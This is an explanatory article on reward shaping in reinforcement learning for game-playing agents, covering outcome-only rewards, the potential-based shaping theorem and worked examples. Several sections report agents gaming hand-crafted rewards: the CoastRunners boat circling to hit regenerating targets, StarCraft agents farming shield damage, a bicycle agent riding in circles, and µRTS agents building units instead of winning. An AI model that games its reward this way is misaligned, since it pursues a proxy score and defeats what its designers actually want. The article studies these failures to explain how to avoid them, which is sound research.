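# Hand-Crafted Intermediate Rewards in Game-Playing AI, and What AlphaGo Zero Shows About Them

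## Rewards at the end of a game, and rewards added along the way

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Games are among the oldest test beds for the method. The designer of a game-playing agent can reward it for the final result alone, or can also reward it during the game for things that experts regard as good, such as captured pieces, territory or gold. These hand-crafted intermediate rewards can speed up learning a great deal, but they take expert work to write and can lead the agent to repeat the expert's mistakes. Critics of such rewards most often cite two Go programs from DeepMind, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero, although DeepMind trained neither of them on intermediate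 rewards.

### Chess as a reinforcement learning problem

In chess, a *state* is a position on the board and anything else that affects the rest of the game, such as whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing moves, usually written π(a|s), the probability of playing move a in state s. The opponent counts as part of the environment, so after the agent moves, the opponent replies, and the agent then faces a new state and receives a reward.

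*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. This is an *outcome-only* reward, also called a sparse or terminal reward.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come:

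Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t counts the agent's moves, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a win on the eightieth step from now is worth 0.99⁷⁹, or about 0.45. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) sets γ to 1 for games such as chess and Go, so that a distant result counts in full. Every term before the last one is zero, so with γ = 1 the return from any position is the result of the game.

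The *value function* gives the average return the agent can expect from a state s if it goes on playing by its policy π:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Under the outcome-only reward with γ = 1, a position's value is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If a draw is impossible, a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. The value depends on who is playing, since a grandmaster may win a position that a beginner would lose. The agent receives rewards from the environment but has to estimate values from experience. An agent rewarded only at the end of the game can therefore still estimate how it stands at move 12, without anyone having written that estimate by hand.

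### Why an outcome-only reward makes learning hard

A game of chess lasts about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150, and at the end the agent receives a single number. Some of its moves helped, some did harm, and many made no difference, but the agent can't tell from that number which were which. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the problem of *credit assignment*: how to divide credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it.

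The crudest solution makes every move of a won game a little more likely in future and every move of a lost game a little less likely. This means a blunder also becomes more likely if the agent went on to win. Such errors cancel out over enough games, but this can take a very large number of games. Suppose that one move in a given position leads to a win 51% of the time and another 50% of the time. To choose between just these two moves, the agent needs about 20,000 games with each before the gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. More generally, Plaat writes that the signal from the end of the game grows less reliable as more steps separate an action from its reward, and that drawing enough samples to compensate takes a lot of computation.

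Learned values ease the problem. In *temporal-difference learning*, the agent corrects its estimate for one position by looking at its estimate for the next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and α is a learning rate. Say that the agent rates its position at 0.1, makes a move, and after the reply rates the new position at 0.3. The reward R is zero, since the game is still going on. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the estimate for the earlier position nevertheless rises from 0.1 to 0.12. Over many games, information about results works its way back from final positions to earlier ones, and a move that raises the estimated value can get credit at once.

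All this depends on the agent sometimes reaching a good result, and an agent that starts with random play may never do so. Suppose an agent must make 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and receives a reward only if all 20 are right. A random attempt succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. In 100,000 random attempts, the agent has about a 9% chance of receiving the reward at least once. Until it does, it has nothing to learn from, because every failed attempt returns the same zero, including those with 19 correct choices.

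If the designer adds a reward for getting the first ten choices right, the agent needs about 1,024 attempts to find those ten by chance. If it then repeats them, it needs about as many again to find the rest, so the added reward cuts the search from a million attempts to about two thousand. With a reward for each correct choice, an agent with a perfect memory could succeed on its second attempt. Real learning algorithms are less efficient than this, and real choices depend on one another, but the size of the reduction explains why designers add extra rewards. The reduction also depends heavily on the designer knowing which ten choices are right.

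The extreme case does occur in practice. Paolo (2022), in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, describes a robot arm that must push a puck to a target and earns a reward only when the puck arrives. Paolo notes that an agent in such a setting may never receive any reward, which makes it impossible to learn a good policy. The best-known example among video games is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of keys, ladders and traps. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play many Atari games well from the screen image, but it did about as well as random play on this one.

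### Intermediate rewards and reward shaping

An *intermediate reward* is a reward that the agent receives before the end of the game for an event or state that the designer considers good or bad. *Reward shaping* means adding such rewards to the original one to speed up learning. In chess, an obvious basis for these rewards is the beginner's scale of piece values: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The designer could add a small reward for every point the agent captures and subtract the same amount for every point it loses. The agent then gets feedback every few moves, so it can learn not to give its queen away even if it has never won a game.

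The size of the intermediate reward can change which move the agent chooses. Suppose the agent can either sacrifice its queen and force checkmate, or win a rook and draw. At 0.02 per point of material, the sacrifice brings 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and the rook brings 0.10, so an agent that maximises its return plays for mate. At 0.1 per point, the sacrifice brings 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the rook brings 0.5, so the same agent takes the draw. The agent correctly maximises its return in both cases, but in the second case the return no longer matches winning.

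In their chapter, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess-playing agent should be rewarded only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre. Otherwise it might find a way to achieve the subgoals without winning, for instance by capturing pieces even when this loses the game. They say the reward should specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". But a reward for winning doesn't help an agent that never wins. Potential-based shaping, one way of adding intermediate rewards, avoids the risk they describe because it provably leaves the best strategy unchanged.

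Rewards given before the end are consistent with the warning when they express part of the goal. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that receives −1 for each step until it escapes. These penalties express the goal of escaping quickly, without giving advice about the route. If the designer gives only +1 for escaping, without discounting, a robot that wanders for hours before finding the exit receives as much as one that walks straight out. Similarly, in a video game where the player's aim is a high score, points during play are the objective itself. Problems arise when the designer rewards things that merely tend to accompany success.

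### Where human knowledge enters a game-playing agent

In a footnote, Sutton and Barto say that the initial policy and the initial value function are better places for an agent's prior knowledge than the reward. A designer could, for example, use the material count as a first guess at the value of a position and let experience correct it. Knowledge can enter in other places too, and arguments about "human knowledge" in game-playing AI often fail to distinguish them. The table uses one example from chess, that the queen is the most valuable piece, to show seven places where a designer's knowledge can enter.

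| Where knowledge enters | The queen's worth, in a chess program | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent earns points for capturing the queen | The quantity the agent maximises |
| Example games | The network first imitates experts, who guard their queens | The policy from which trial and error starts |
| Input features | The network receives a material count as well as the raw board | The facts it need not work out for itself |
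| Search heuristics | The program skips lines of play that lose the queen for nothing | The continuations it examines before moving |
| Extra prediction targets | The network also learns to forecast the final material count | What its internal layers come to represent |
| Training curriculum | Early training games start with the agent a queen ahead | The positions it learns from, and their order |
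| Rules | The program knows how the queen moves, but not what it is worth | The game itself, and the ability to simulate it |

Habits learned from expert games, hand-crafted rewards and search heuristics differ considerably in how easily training can correct their mistakes. If the reward depends only on results, later training can remove a habit that loses games. Training can't correct a mistaken reward in this way, because the learning algorithm uses the reward to measure improvement. A search heuristic can do lasting harm even when the objective is correct, because the program doesn't observe the results of the moves it skips.

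Extra prediction targets, or *auxiliary targets*, are the easiest to confuse with rewards. In both cases an expert picks a quantity and the training process scores the agent on it, but with an auxiliary target the score applies to the agent's forecast rather than its moves. A network that correctly predicts the loss of its queen scores well, and keeping the queen would not improve that score. Nearly every board-game program has the rules of the game, including programs whose makers describe them as free of human knowledge. The rules matter because a program that can simulate the game exactly can look ahead, which many tasks outside board games do not allow. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero differ in several rows of the table, but not in the first.

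### Self-play, ablation and Elo

In *self-play*, an agent trains on games against itself or its earlier versions, so it needs no human opponents, and its opponent gets stronger as it does. Self-play also changes the exploration problem. The usual scoring rules for Go prevent ties by giving White compensation that includes half a point, so even two players who move at random produce a win and a loss every game. Credit assignment remains hard, but an agent rewarded only for the outcome has something to learn from after its first game, which is not the case in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Success with outcome-only rewards in Go therefore does not by itself show that they would work in a single-player game with a distant goal.

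To find out what a component contributes, researchers run an *ablation*, in which they remove or change that component, keep everything else the same, train again and compare the results. If two programs differ in their reward, network and computing budget, a match between them shows which is stronger but not why.

Researchers usually express the comparison in *Elo* points, on a scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. The formula, as it appears in *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a program that plays several board games, turns a gap between two ratings into a probability:

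P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((e(B) − e(A))/400))

where e(A) and e(B) are the two ratings. If A stands 200 points above B, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the probability is 1/1.316, or 76%. A gap of 400 points gives 91%. When draws are possible, the figure is an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win.

After a series of games, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores, where K limits how far one game can shift the rating. *AlphaViT* uses K = 8. With that setting, a player expected to score 7.6 out of 10 against an opponent rated 200 points lower gains about 11 points by scoring 9.

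Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and a single number per player cannot capture every relation between players. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of rock, paper and scissors. All three receive the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest for every pairing, although each has a certain winner. Game-playing agents can form similar cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Ratings from self-play need particular care. In *Impartial Games* (2022), a study of agents that learn the matchstick game Nim, each new agent starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses rating only against other agents from the same training process. A rating of 1,500 in that pool therefore does not show how the agent would fare against a player rated 1,500 elsewhere.

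## When an added reward leaves the best strategy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. An agent that keeps falling over is unlikely to reach such a goal by luck, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the added reward whenever it rode towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode away.

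Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reproduces the fault in a short row of squares. Every step earns −1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step to the right. One step right and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than it would for reaching the goal, however large the goal reward is. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes the same problem in a robot footballer. If it gets a reward for touching the ball, it may "vibrate" against the ball and never try to score.

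Discounting puts a limit on what such a loop can earn, but the limit may still be higher than the value of the goal. Take an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 that stands next to both a finish line and a checkpoint. Finishing ends the game and pays 10 at once. To encourage progress, the designer also pays 1 for every step onto the checkpoint. The agent can step on, step off and step on again, and so collect 1 on every second step:

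1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.26

This is more than the 10 from finishing immediately, so the best policy is never to finish. Even one trip to the checkpoint before finishing gives a higher return, 1 + 0.9025 × 10 = 10.025. The agent faces the same choice after each trip, so it keeps putting off the finish.

The designer could lower the bonus, and here any value below 0.975 would work. But that threshold depends on the discount factor and the reward for finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 50 and the bonus has to stay below 0.2. A real game has far too many possible loops to check one by one.

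A safer method is to give each state a score, called its *potential* and written Φ (phi), and reward the agent for changes in that score. The added reward is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. If Φ is 1 on the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else, stepping onto the checkpoint gives a reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and stepping off gives 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second reward comes one step later, so at the start of the loop it counts as −0.95, and the two cancel. An agent that loops forever gets a total of 0, while one that finishes at once gets 10. An agent that makes one trip to the checkpoint and then finishes gets 9.025, the same as it would without the added reward.

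Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount on the new state's potential. Without it, stepping onto the checkpoint adds 1 and stepping off subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.95 because it comes later, so each loop gains 0.05. That gain is harmless here, but it grows with the potential. If the checkpoint had a potential of 20, each loop would gain 20 − 19 = 1, and the agent would again prefer looping to finishing.

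### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the original reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and γ is its own discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then optimal without it, and the reverse also holds. The potential does not have to be a good guide to the game. A designer who gives high scores to terrible positions still leaves the best strategy where it was.

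The proof takes a few lines. Follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. This is called a telescoping sum, and after n steps it leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a process that goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The return has then changed by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent began. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

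*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) connects the result to physics, where the energy needed to move through certain force fields depends only on the start and end points. A hill walker who returns to the starting point, for example, has climbed as far as they have descended. For the bicycle, the designer could use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Without discounting, riding ten metres closer would then earn 10, riding ten metres away would lose 10, and riding a full circle would earn nothing overall.

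Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, usually called the necessity half of the theorem. If an added reward can't be written as a difference of potentials, it changes the best policy in at least one environment, though it may be harmless in others. In the checkpoint game, a plain bonus of 0.5 is harmless because looping earns only 5.13 and finishing earns 10. If finishing earned 4, the same bonus would keep the agent from ever finishing. So a designer who knows the environment well can safely use other kinds of reward, but has to check each one against that environment, which isn't necessary for a reward based on a potential.

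The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which actions lead where. Jenner and colleagues showed that partial knowledge often doesn't help. For example, the designer may know that the agent moves on a grid and can't jump between distant squares, but not know where the walls are. As long as the agent might be able to choose between any two squares it could reach next, potentials are still the only added rewards that are safe in every environment fitting that description.

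### Why the potential must be zero at the end of a game

Because most games end, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink to zero. Its value depends on the final state, and therefore on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent is one step away from two possible endings. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 but has a potential of 10. If the agent's current state has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore picks the ending with no real reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it is in practically every application.

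The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the game ends. Grześ had earlier suggested cancelling only the added reward for the final step, but this moves the problem to the states just before the end. The rule also applies when the designer stops a training game after a fixed number of moves. The last position in that game gets a potential of zero, though it can keep its usual potential in games that continue past it.

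This explains why the chess agent with a reward of 0.1 per point of material preferred winning a rook and drawing to sacrificing its queen and giving checkmate. With γ = 1 and ignoring pawn promotion, its added reward was already a difference of potentials, where Φ was 0.1 times the material balance. The designer's only mistake was not setting Φ to 0 in the final position. With that change, the last move adds back the 0.9 lost in the queen sacrifice, or subtracts the 0.5 gained from the rook. Starting from equal material, the sacrifice is then worth exactly 1 and the draw exactly 0, so the agent plays for mate. It still gets feedback on captures throughout the game, but the last move cancels the total.

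### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that an agent with potential-based rewards behaves exactly like an agent without them that starts from different estimates. The result concerns agents that store a *Q-value* for every state and action, written Q(s, a), which is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. In *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm of this kind, the agent changes Q(s, a) after each step in proportion to an error:

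r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. With the shaping reward, the error becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A second agent with no shaping reward would compute exactly this error if each of its Q-values started out higher by Φ(s), the potential of the state it belongs to. Given the same experience, both agents would then make the same corrections, so their estimates would stay exactly Φ(s) apart throughout training. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the two agents would agree on which action looks best. They would also choose actions with the same probabilities under common exploration rules, such as sometimes picking an action at random or favouring actions that look better, because these rules depend only on differences between Q-values.

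The designer's knowledge therefore acts as a first guess that experience can overwrite. Sutton and Barto recommended putting prior knowledge in the initial value function, and potential-based shaping has the same effect. When Q-values are stored in a table, Wiewiora advises using the potential to set their initial values and leaving the reward unchanged. The added reward can still be useful with a neural network or a continuous range of states, because the starting estimates are harder to set by hand.

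The equivalence also suggests the best possible potential, which is the true value of each state under optimal play. Klassen notes that every state in the shaped problem then has an optimal value of zero. The expected shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward. Nobody knows the true values in advance, but a rough estimate can be easy to write. Ng and colleagues worked with a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1. An attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8, which is −10 for a square eight moves away.

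In a second version of the grid, the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, giving it five subgoals including the final one. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is a rough estimate of the steps needed for the journey and n is the number of subgoals already reached. If t is 100 and the agent has reached two subgoals, the potential is −50. Subgoals used this way can guide an agent without the risk that it pursues them for their own sake.

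A poor first guess can still slow learning considerably. If the estimate for an action starts out 5 too high and the learning rate is 0.1, the agent needs 44 corrections to bring the error below 0.05, even if every correction aims at exactly the right value. In a large game, it may never see the same position 44 times. Starting values that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora points out that when the agent has to find a goal, low values can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments. Parr also notes the wasted exploration but considers the damage limited, because the optimal policy has not changed. The agent benefits from this if training continues until it finds that policy.

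### Games with two or more players

So far the opponent has counted as part of the environment, which works if the opponent has a fixed policy. In self-play the opponent learns too, and each player's best policy depends on the other's. The usual goal is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria. If all players but one keep their policies fixed, that player faces an ordinary environment, in which shaping shifts the return of all its policies by the same amount. Its best reply is therefore the same with or without the added reward. This holds for every player, however many of them receive the added reward. Wiewiora's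 equivalence between shaping and starting values also holds with multiple players.

Shaping can nevertheless change which equilibrium the players reach, because it changes what they explore. This makes little difference in theory in a two-player game such as chess or Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and all equilibria give the same result, but it can matter in cooperative games. Grześ discusses a game in which one of two partners can choose a sure payoff of 9 or lead both into a second round, where they get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. The strategies that yield 9 and 10 are both equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko note that potential-based shaping had raised the chance of reaching a better equilibrium in earlier applications to multi-agent systems.

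The rule about final states matters just as much with several players. If the designer of the partners' game leaves a large positive potential on the final state with a reward of −10, ending there becomes an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

### Advice that is hard to write as a potential

Experts often know what to do in a situation without being able to score every situation. In the cart-pole task, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, good advice is to push the cart in the direction the pole leans. A bonus for doing so rewards an action, and in general no potential over states reproduces it. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) tried to use such advice without changing the optimal policy.

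The potential can depend on the action as well as the state. The telescoping sum then leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which varies with the first action, so the agent has to add the potential back to its Q-values to compare actions fairly. An earlier method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, learned such a potential during training from whatever bonuses the expert gave. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent still needs the correction when this potential starts at zero, contrary to what the method's developers had argued. The correction depends on the current potential, which moves away from zero as soon as learning begins.

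They tested the method on a two-by-two grid with an "expert" who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, and more random exploration didn't help. With the proper correction, it found the route. But when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal instead, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without any advice. The potential kept changing, so the amount the agent added back no longer matched the amounts included in its earlier rewards.

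Their own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the reward alone and fades the advice out. The agent keeps two estimates for each action: Q(s, a), the return from the game itself, and A(s, a), the total of the expert's bonuses that it can expect from then on. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ (xi) is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C in each later one until it reaches zero. Early in training, when the Q-values are still poor, the advice guides the agent's actions. Once ξ is zero, the agent acts on Q alone, which has never included the expert's bonuses. The agent therefore learns the optimal policy whenever the underlying algorithm would have found it.

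With misleading advice on the small grid, the agent still found the shortest route. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and on the cart-pole task. But the researchers tuned C to the advice. On the small grid, they set it to 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice, so the bad advice disappeared ten times as fast. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune C this way, and has to weigh the benefit of good advice against the time lost to bad advice.

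### Potential-based shaping in deep learning

The theorem is about optimal policies, but a neural network trained for a limited time usually doesn't reach one, and the added reward can affect which policy it learns instead. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests what should be the most favourable case, a trading game between a broker and a trader. The game has an exact mathematical solution, so the researchers could use the true optimal values as the potential. They trained five pairs of networks with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks in each pair had the same starting weights and market data, but only one received the shaped reward.

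Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14) and helped in three of the five pairs. Even a perfect potential gave no reliable improvement, though five pairs are too few to rule out a substantial gain or loss. Noise may be part of the explanation. Shaping provided information about each action sooner, but it also increased the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%.

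*RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping learning agents within safety rules, reports more mixed results from a grid world. An automatically generated potential made learning somewhat unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. Under a second learning algorithm, the agent retreated to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. Another shaping scheme, which also started from the idea of potentials, improved learning with both algorithms. The choice of potential evidently matters a great deal in practice, although in theory any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

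Other researchers let a program supply the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Adamczyk and colleagues that uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value. The estimate should approach the ideal potential as the agent improves, and Adamczyk and colleagues found that agents trained faster across a suite of Atari games. *A Unified Framework* warns of a feedback loop, since the agent learns its values from rewards that those values helped to set. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model trained on images and text assesses how close the agent is to its goal.

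Both methods change the potential during training, which the original proof did not cover. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to this case in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. When the agent leaves a state, it has to use the potential that the state had when the agent entered it, so that the amount subtracted on leaving still cancels the amount added on entering.

Better learning algorithms can also make shaping unnecessary. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the target in the 1998 bicycle experiment was 1,000 metres from the start. It also reports that some twenty years later, a single agent with a more advanced algorithm learned to steer a bicycle to its target without falling over and without any shaping.

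A guarantee that the best policy stays the same is only as good as the original reward. *medR* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to medical treatment, starts from a reward based on whether the patient survives. The paper questions whether survival alone defines ideal care, so it uses potentials to describe the patient's condition without trying to preserve the original optimum. The choice of original reward is less of a concern in chess or Go, where winning is the goal.

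Several recent projects use the formula without relying on the theorem. *PGPO* (2026) trains agents on tasks that take many turns. It estimates a situation's potential from the results of a group of attempts that passed through it, and credits each action with the change in potential. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It takes from the theorem the idea that credit should rise with each valid step and collapse at the first error, but it claims no formal guarantee because the true value of each partial proof is unavailable. OpenAI also followed the formula only loosely in the rewards for its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five.

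## How hand-chosen rewards lead agents to play worse

Designers often reward useful-looking events directly instead of using differences of potentials. The strategy that earns the most reward is then not guaranteed to be the best way to play, so an agent can play worse as it learns to earn more reward.

### Rewards the agent can collect forever

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong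 way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect success in the race. Anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have thought the agent was an excellent racer. DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward that had changed the optimal policy. The reward has the same fault as the one in the bicycle experiment, since the agent earns points when a target falls and loses none when the target reappears.

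A second case comes from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways their developers did not expect. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers involved, describes the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. To guide learning, the designers rewarded agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. But units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. The agents learned to spare weakened Protoss units, wait for their shields to recover, and attack them again.

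Suppose an enemy unit has 80 hit points and 80 shield points, its shields regenerate, and each point of damage earns the agent 1. Killing the unit before its shields regenerate earns 160, but stripping its shields ten times before killing it earns 880. If the designers had also subtracted 1 for every shield point the unit regained, stripping the shields repeatedly would have earned nothing extra.

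Designers sometimes have little choice but to use such a signal. In NetHack, the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for this alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which goes up when they kill monsters, collect gold or descend. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters.

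### Rewards worth more than winning

Even when an agent can't collect a reward forever, the reward may outweigh the result of the game. µRTS is a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build workers and combat units, and try to destroy each other's forces. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) trained agents with a reward of +10 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The agents also received +4 for each combat unit they produced, +1 for each worker, each resource harvested and each valid attack, and +0.2 for each building.

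Imagine that an agent can attack now and win 90% of the time, or build three more combat units first and win only 60% of the time, because the delay gives the enemy time to prepare. These probabilities are invented, but the rewards are the real ones. If everything else is equal, the expected rewards are:

- Attack now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8
- Build first: 3 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 14

The agent builds first, although this makes it four times as likely to lose. The designer would have to raise both the reward for winning and the penalty for losing to more than 20 to reverse this choice.

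Discounting makes the problem worse, because the agent gets the reward for a unit immediately and the reward for winning only at the end. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Huang and colleagues used, a guaranteed win 92 steps away is worth 10 × 0.99⁹², or about 3.97, less than the reward for producing one combat unit now.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn more reward from other good behaviour than from winning. They say they picked the reward weights by hand with very little tuning. They avoided very large rewards for winning because, anecdotally, large reward values can make reinforcement learning work less well. In almost all their experiments, agents trained from different random starting points earned similar total shaped rewards, but their win–loss results could differ drastically. They call this a common drawback of reward shaping, in which agents sometimes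 "overfit to the shaped rewards".

The reward still produced a very strong player. After about 60 hours of training on a single machine, the best agent won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 other programs, including past competition entrants. The researchers trained several agents on the shaped reward but used win–loss results to choose which ones to test against the pool, discarding agents that had collected rewards without learning to win.

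An earlier experiment, in *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), compared shaped and outcome-only rewards in the same game. The shaped reward gave 5 points for winning and 7 for each combat unit, so a single unit was worth more than a win. The opponent chose its moves at random, with a bias towards attacking and gathering resources. On a scale from −1 for losing every game to +1 for winning every game, agents trained only on the outcome averaged −0.07 and agents trained on the shaped reward averaged 0.08. In a typical game, an agent trained on the shaped reward had built an economy and an army but had still not won after 6,000 time steps.

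Huang and Ontañón then used the shaped reward only as a guide. They trained two agents side by side, a helper that learned from the shaped reward and a main agent that learned only from wins and losses. At first the helper chose 95% of the moves, but its share later fell to zero. This resembles the fading advice that Behboudian and colleagues used, except that the advice comes from a second agent. The best version averaged 0.52 and almost always learned to attack early with its workers, an efficient way to beat a random opponent. But the method was unreliable. The average varied widely across the ten training runs, and it fell to 0.11 without an extra rule that skipped updates from batches of play containing no reward.

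A similar problem arose in the full game of StarCraft II, where agents can train on a running score built in by Blizzard, the game's maker. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found that this score and the win rate did not always rise together, especially against weak opponents. An agent trying to raise its score may miss its best opportunity to win by ignoring a chance to attack the enemy base. Against a strong opponent, though, rewarding only wins gave relatively poor results, probably because the agent rarely won.

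In *CoupVisor*, Huynh (2026) changed the reward while keeping the network and the data the same. All training used records of simulated games of Coup, in which players bluff about the cards they hold. A deep Q-learning agent rewarded for short-term gains in coins and for keeping cards did much worse than a program that simply imitated the recorded players. With a reward aligned with winning, the same type of agent beat every program in the comparison. However, this second reward gave credit for choosing the same move as the eventual winner of a recorded game, rather than for the results of the agent's own games, so part of the improvement may come from imitating better players.

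### Winning by more or winning more often

In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Designers might still reward an agent for its final margin, because strong players usually accumulate points and the margin carries more information than a bare win or loss. But this reward can lead the agent to accept a greater risk of losing in exchange for a larger win.

Suppose one plan gives a 70% chance of winning by 30 points and a 30% chance of losing by 10. Another gives a 95% chance of winning by 5 and a 5% chance of losing by 5. The first has an expected margin of 18 points and the second 4.5, so a program rewarded for its margin picks the first, even though that plan loses six times as often as the second.

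The same reward also makes a program too cautious when it is behind. The next table assumes that the final margin follows a bell curve, with the standard deviation measuring its uncertainty.

| Position | Plan | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Give up points to settle the game | +3 | 2 | 93% |
| Ahead | Keep every point | +5 | 5 | 84% |
| Behind | Start a complicated fight | −8 | 16 | 31% |
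| Behind | Keep every point | −5 | 5 | 16% |

A player who only wants to win should avoid uncertainty when ahead and seek it when behind, even if that means giving up points. A program that maximises its expected margin does not give up those points, which lowers its chance of winning in both situations.

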